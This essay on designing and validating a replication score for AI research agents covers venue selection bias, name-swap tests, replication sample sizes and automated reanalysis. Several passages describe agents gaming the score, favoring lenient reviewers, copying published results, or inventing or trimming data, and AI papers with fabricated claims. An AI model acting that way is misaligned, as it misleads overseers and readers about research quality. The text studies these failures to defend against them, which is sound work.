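Authors have their reputations before they write a paper. Which journal publishes the paper depends on both its content and those reputations, so a model that compares only papers from the same journal can find a link between reputation and reliability that does not exist among papers in general.

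Suppose half of the papers submitted to a journal are sound, half have famous authors, and soundness and fame are unrelated. The journal accepts 60% of sound papers by famous authors and 30% of sound papers by unknown ones. It also accepts 30% of unsound papers by famous authors but only 5% of unsound papers by unknown ones. Among the papers it publishes, 67% of those by famous authors are sound, compared with 86% of those by unknown authors.

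Among the journal's papers, those by famous authors are now less likely to replicate, because an unknown author usually needed a sound finding to get in. If sound findings replicate 70% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the journal's papers by famous authors will replicate 53% of the time and its other papers 63%. A model that includes the journal as an input compares papers within each journal in this way, and could learn to penalize famous authors for no good reason.

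Some evidence suggests that reputation affects acceptance. Neveu and Neveu (2025), in *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing*, studied *Nature* and 32 related journals from 1990 to 2020. They compared what authors published in a journal in the two years before and after a new editor arrived. Among authors with the same earlier record in the journal, the editor's former co-authors had 2.2 times the odds of publishing there after the appointment. Each article an author had published there in the previous two years multiplied the odds by 2.6, whether or not the author knew the editor.

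The second figure could simply mean that successful authors keep writing good papers. The first is harder to explain by quality, because the advantage appeared when a former colleague became an editor. The advantage was also smaller for editors appointed after February 2018, when the journals introduced a policy on non-financial conflicts of interest. Neveu and Neveu acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish the cause. They had no record of individual rejected papers, and only 56 editors had former co-authors who published in their journals during these periods. They looked for signs that the co-authors had started submitting more papers, and concluded that this could explain little of the difference.

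Leaving the journal out of the model doesn't undo all of this selection, because nearly all the training papers are published. It also lets a journal's house style affect the weights of writing cues. But including the journal would distort the weights for authors and content, and holding it constant afterward would not repair them. Leaving it out also discards no information about the agent's paper, which has no journal yet. The same reasoning applies to the paper's citations, which also depend on content and reputation and may reflect a failed replication.

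### A decision for each feature

The recommendations below are judgments based on these calculations and the replication studies described earlier. "Hold constant" means including the feature in training and then giving every paper the same value.

| Feature | If the agent cannot choose it | If the agent can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Author record | Hold constant if there are several hundred replications and a clear effect; otherwise leave out | The same, and never score with the real value |
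| Institution | Leave out, unless a larger dataset shows a clear effect; then hold constant | The same, and never score with the real value |
| Venue | Leave out | Leave out, even if the agent names a target journal |
| Paper's citations | Leave out | Leave out |
| Field | Hold constant to train or compare agents; use a shrunken replication rate to decide which findings to trust | Hold constant, or assign the field before the agent starts |

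Of these features, only field has a real value that can still be useful in the final score, mainly to readers deciding how much to trust findings from social and cognitive psychology.

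## How can a correction be tested on an agent's own papers?

A developer can check whether a correction changes the score as intended by swapping names and labels on the same paper, testing the score on an unfamiliar field, and comparing what agents learn from the corrected and uncorrected scores. But only replications of a random sample of the agent's papers can show whether its findings hold up. About 96 replications would estimate the agent's replication rate to within 10 percentage points, and nearly 800 might be needed to show that one score leads to better research than another. AI can now rerun many analyses cheaply, but rerunning them mostly tests reproducibility. The designs and sample sizes here are derived, because none of the studies below ran this whole sequence of tests on a research agent.

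### Swapping details on the same paper

The developer copies an agent's draft, changes only the authors' names, the university, the target journal or the field label, and scores every copy. Each copy describes the same study, so the chance of replicating is the same. If the developer holds the author record constant, new names should not change the score. If the score does change, author information is affecting it in some other way, perhaps because the software still reads the university from the title page.

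The ranking of drafts needs its own check, because an interaction between reputation and content can reverse it. For drafts 1 and 2, the developer can measure this interaction in log-odds:

interaction = (draft 1 with famous name − draft 1 with unknown name) − (draft 2 with famous name − draft 2 with unknown name)

Suppose draft 1 has the larger sample, draft 2 has the clearer method, and the rewards are the same as in the earlier example. The interaction is (0.2 − 0.8) − (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.8. Draft 1's reward is 0.5 higher than draft 2's under the unknown name and 0.3 lower under the famous one.

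A language model may also score the same text differently on two occasions, so the developer should score some unchanged copies twice. If swapping names reverses 12% of pairs and plain rescoring reverses 10%, the names have little effect.

The developer can rewrite finished papers to add or remove a writing cue that prestigious authors share, while keeping the data and results the same. This tests whether holding prestige constant has removed the extra reward for that cue, which name swaps don't test. In the worked example, adding exact numbers to the abstract should raise the uncorrected score by 0.26 and the corrected score by 0.20. An increase about 0.06 smaller after correction would show that the correction worked as designed.

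### Leaving out a field or a period

The developer can also train the score on every field but one and test it on the field left out, or train on older papers and test on newer ones. An agent's papers will differ from the training data at least as much as these test papers do, so a score that fails either test is unlikely to work on the agent's papers.

The available test sets are small. SCORE had 58 psychology papers, and an AUC of 0.70 measured on that many has a margin of error of about 0.14. With its 13 education papers, the margin is about 0.29, so the true AUC could be anywhere from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

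Testing on a left-out field is also a poor way to detect the benefit of the correction. Suppose that in that field the cue is unrelated to prestige and half the papers have prestigious authors. Papers with the cue then replicate 55% of the time and papers without it 35%. The corrected model predicts these rates exactly, and the uncorrected model predicts 58% and 32%. The uncorrected model's Brier score is worse by only 0.0009, a difference that would take more than 8,000 papers to detect reliably. The rewriting test can find the same error with a handful of papers because it compares the scores directly.

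### Training one agent on each score

In a more demanding test, the developer trains two copies of the same agent, one on the uncorrected score and one on the corrected score, with the same tasks and amount of computing. The developer then grades both agents' papers with both scores. If the agent trained on the uncorrected score improves a lot on that score but hardly at all on the corrected one, it has mostly learned to change features that the correction discounts. Its papers should show which ones, such as more exact numbers in abstracts, a different field or extra co-authors.

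The developer can also run a version of the test without any training, which takes less compute. One agent writes 16 drafts for each task, and the developer compares the drafts that rank highest under each score. This shows which kinds of drafts each score favors among those the agent already writes, but not what new tricks the agent might learn in training.

Agents can favor a lenient grader even when they haven't been trained on its scores. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which two agents each spent up to six days on a research question and checked their drafts with several AI review tools. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers.

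### Why the agent's papers need real replications

All these tests compare scores with other scores or with the results of human research. The score learned its writing cues from human-written papers, and once an agent puts exact numbers in every abstract, those numbers no longer distinguish good studies from bad ones. A corrected score could pass every swap test and still give 0.55 to papers that replicate 35% of the time.

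Research on AI-written papers gives reason to expect such errors. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a system whose papers scored 6.1 out of 10 with language models and 3.8 with human reviewers. It also describes a test in which an automated review accepted ten of 45 AI-written manuscripts. Human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. In a larger assessment, 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity problems, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. None of these projects measured replication, but they show that a manuscript can look much better than the research behind it.

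The replication sample has to be random, because a developer who tests whichever papers are easiest to test will learn only about those. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample after the agent has finished the papers, so that the agent cannot take extra care with the ones that will be tested.

### How many replications are enough?

For a replication rate *p*, the number needed for a 95% margin of error *m* is:

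*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.10, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96. Halving the margin quadruples the sample size.

Comparing two agents takes more, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

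For 50% against 60%, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, or roughly 390.

| Goal | Replications |
|---|---|
| Estimate one agent's rate to within 10 points | 96 |
| Estimate it to within 7.7 points | 164, the number of papers in SCORE |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 384 |
| Detect 50% against 70% | About 90 per agent |
| Detect 50% against 60% | About 390 per agent |

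The last comparison would take about 780 replications, nearly five times the number of papers in SCORE. If a developer split 164 replications evenly between two agents, they would have about a 25% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the correction didn't help.

The developer can run far fewer replications by replicating drafts only from tasks where the two scores choose different ones. Suppose this happens in one task out of five, and in those tasks the corrected score's choices replicate 60% of the time and the other score's choices 50%. Over all tasks, the difference is only two points, and detecting it would take nearly 10,000 random papers for each score. Replicating both drafts from about 390 of the tasks where the scores disagree would be enough. This comparison shows which score chooses better, but it doesn't estimate the agent's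 overall replication rate.

### Resetting the level and testing the slope

By replicating a random sample of the agent's papers, a developer can correct scores that are too high or too low on average. The sample can also show whether higher-scoring papers replicate more often. Suppose a developer tries to replicate 96 papers with an average score of 0.65, and half of the attempts succeed. The table gives two ways this could happen.

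| Papers | Average score | Replicated, case A | Replicated, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 with the higher scores | 0.75 | 29 (60%) | 24 (50%) |
| 48 with the lower scores | 0.55 | 19 (40%) | 24 (50%) |

In case A, the scores are too high, but the gap between the two halves is about right. Subtracting 0.65 from every paper's log-odds lowers a score of 0.75 to 0.61 and a score of 0.55 to 0.39, close to the observed rates. In case B, the same subtraction would correct the average, but readers still couldn't use the score to tell which papers to trust.

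The usual way to test both at once is to fit this equation to the results:

log-odds of replication = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

A score that needs no correction has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The slope *b* is close to 1 in case A and 0 in case B. An agent that has learned to raise its score without improving its research would push *b* toward 0.

With 96 papers, the level is much easier to correct than the slope. The gap between the two halves has a margin of error of about 20 points, so case B would barely rule out the 20-point gap the scores predicted. Sampling more papers with very high and very low scores makes the slope test more precise, though the developer then needs to weight the results when estimating the average.

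### Does automated checking lower the cost?

Language models have made reanalysis much cheaper. For each of the 180 SCORE studies that Holtdirk and colleagues examined, a language model received the paper, a claim and the data, then wrote and ran its own analysis five times. Each run could cost at most $5, so five runs on each of 96 papers would cost no more than $2,400 in model fees. By comparison, Wehr and colleagues paid their participants about $4,500 for one dataset. At that price, new data would cost about $432,000 for 96 replications and about $3.5 million for 780.

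The model produced a usable effect size for 169 of the 180 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of them and came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 24%, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between groups in standard deviations). In 82 studies that people had also reanalyzed, the model matched the original conclusion 95% of the time and the human analysts did so 83% of the time. These rates don't show how well the model would detect a wrong conclusion, because a model that always answered "the data support the claim" would have matched every time.

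For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the model analyzed data from a replication instead. It recovered the original effect size less often for these studies, as one would expect if some of the effects did not replicate.

Automated checking can be expensive even for machine-learning papers, which look easier to check because their experiments run on computers. In July 2026, a company called SAI used AI to examine all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that SAI completed 105 reruns. More than 40% of the claims reproduced in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the total as 92, counting only papers with at least five testable claims. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about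 $8,900, and the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers.

In a public event that covered more of the same conference, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers in 19 days, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, a falsified or contested claim in 23%, and a full reproduction in 266 (12%). Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

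Many failures in such projects come from missing files or from the checking agent itself. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI models, none of them among the strongest available, 100 papers from another leading conference, NeurIPS. The best model reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. No model reproduced more than 15% when there was no code. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures before publication. For 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks, there was no reason to ask the authors for anything, for instance because they had already declared that the full experiment would take too long. Dong, Zhang and Zheng also report that the ICML organizers withdrew one finding against a paper because the rerun had compared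 times in different units.

Agents are more dependable when they point to a specific mismatch that a person can verify. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues report 609 discrepancies between papers and code in 87 repositories. Researchers checked 120 of them and judged 1.7% incorrect.

An agent's own papers should be easier to check, since a developer can require the agent to save its code and data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. A developer could use such records to reject papers with wrong numbers before paying for replications.

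Reanalysis can also slightly reduce the number of replications needed. If the checker has examined every paper and its verdicts correlate with replication results at *r*, a standard statistical adjustment reduces the required sample by a fraction *r*². A correlation of 0.3 would reduce 96 replications to 87, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them to 72. The studies here did not measure that correlation for agents' papers.

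Automating replication itself is harder. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE claims, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. The agents could design and run the analyses but struggled to find new data. For about half the claims, human teams had needed to run new experiments, which searching for existing data cannot replace. Computer experiments are an exception, because an agent can often generate new data by using fresh test cases.

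### What if the checker shares the scorer's biases?

The model that checks a paper may have been trained on much of the same text as the model that scored it. If both give confident writing too much credit, the check will seem to confirm the score when both are wrong. Using a checker from a different developer helps only partly, because the training data overlap.

The wording of the request can matter too. Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that subtle changes in instructions could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the claim. In Holtdirk and colleagues' study, telling the model to be supportive rather than skeptical changed the share of recovered effect sizes by only four percentage points.

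Blinding the checker to the published results is a stronger safeguard. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tested this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), using 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. One model extracted the methods and left out the results. An agent then received only this description, the data and blank tables. Ordinary software compared the agent's numbers with the published ones. In earlier versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. The blinded agents got the direction of 75% to 91% of the effects right, depending on the system, compared with 68% for always guessing positive. More than 80% of the best system's estimates were within the original 95% margin of error.

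A developer could do the same with an agent's papers by removing the names, the prose and the claimed direction of the effect. The developer could then swap names on the checker's inputs to see whether any bias remained. It is advisable to run the checker several times per paper, because when Kohler and colleagues repeated the process, at least a quarter of the paired estimates differed by more than that margin.

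Blinding doesn't help if an agent invents its data or drops inconvenient participants before saving the file, because even an unbiased checker will reproduce the false result from that file. New data avoid this problem if someone else collects them from people the agent has never dealt with and fixes the criterion for success in advance. If the developer then uses the results to retrain the score or the agent, the next version needs a new random sample of papers, because the agent may have learned to write different ones.
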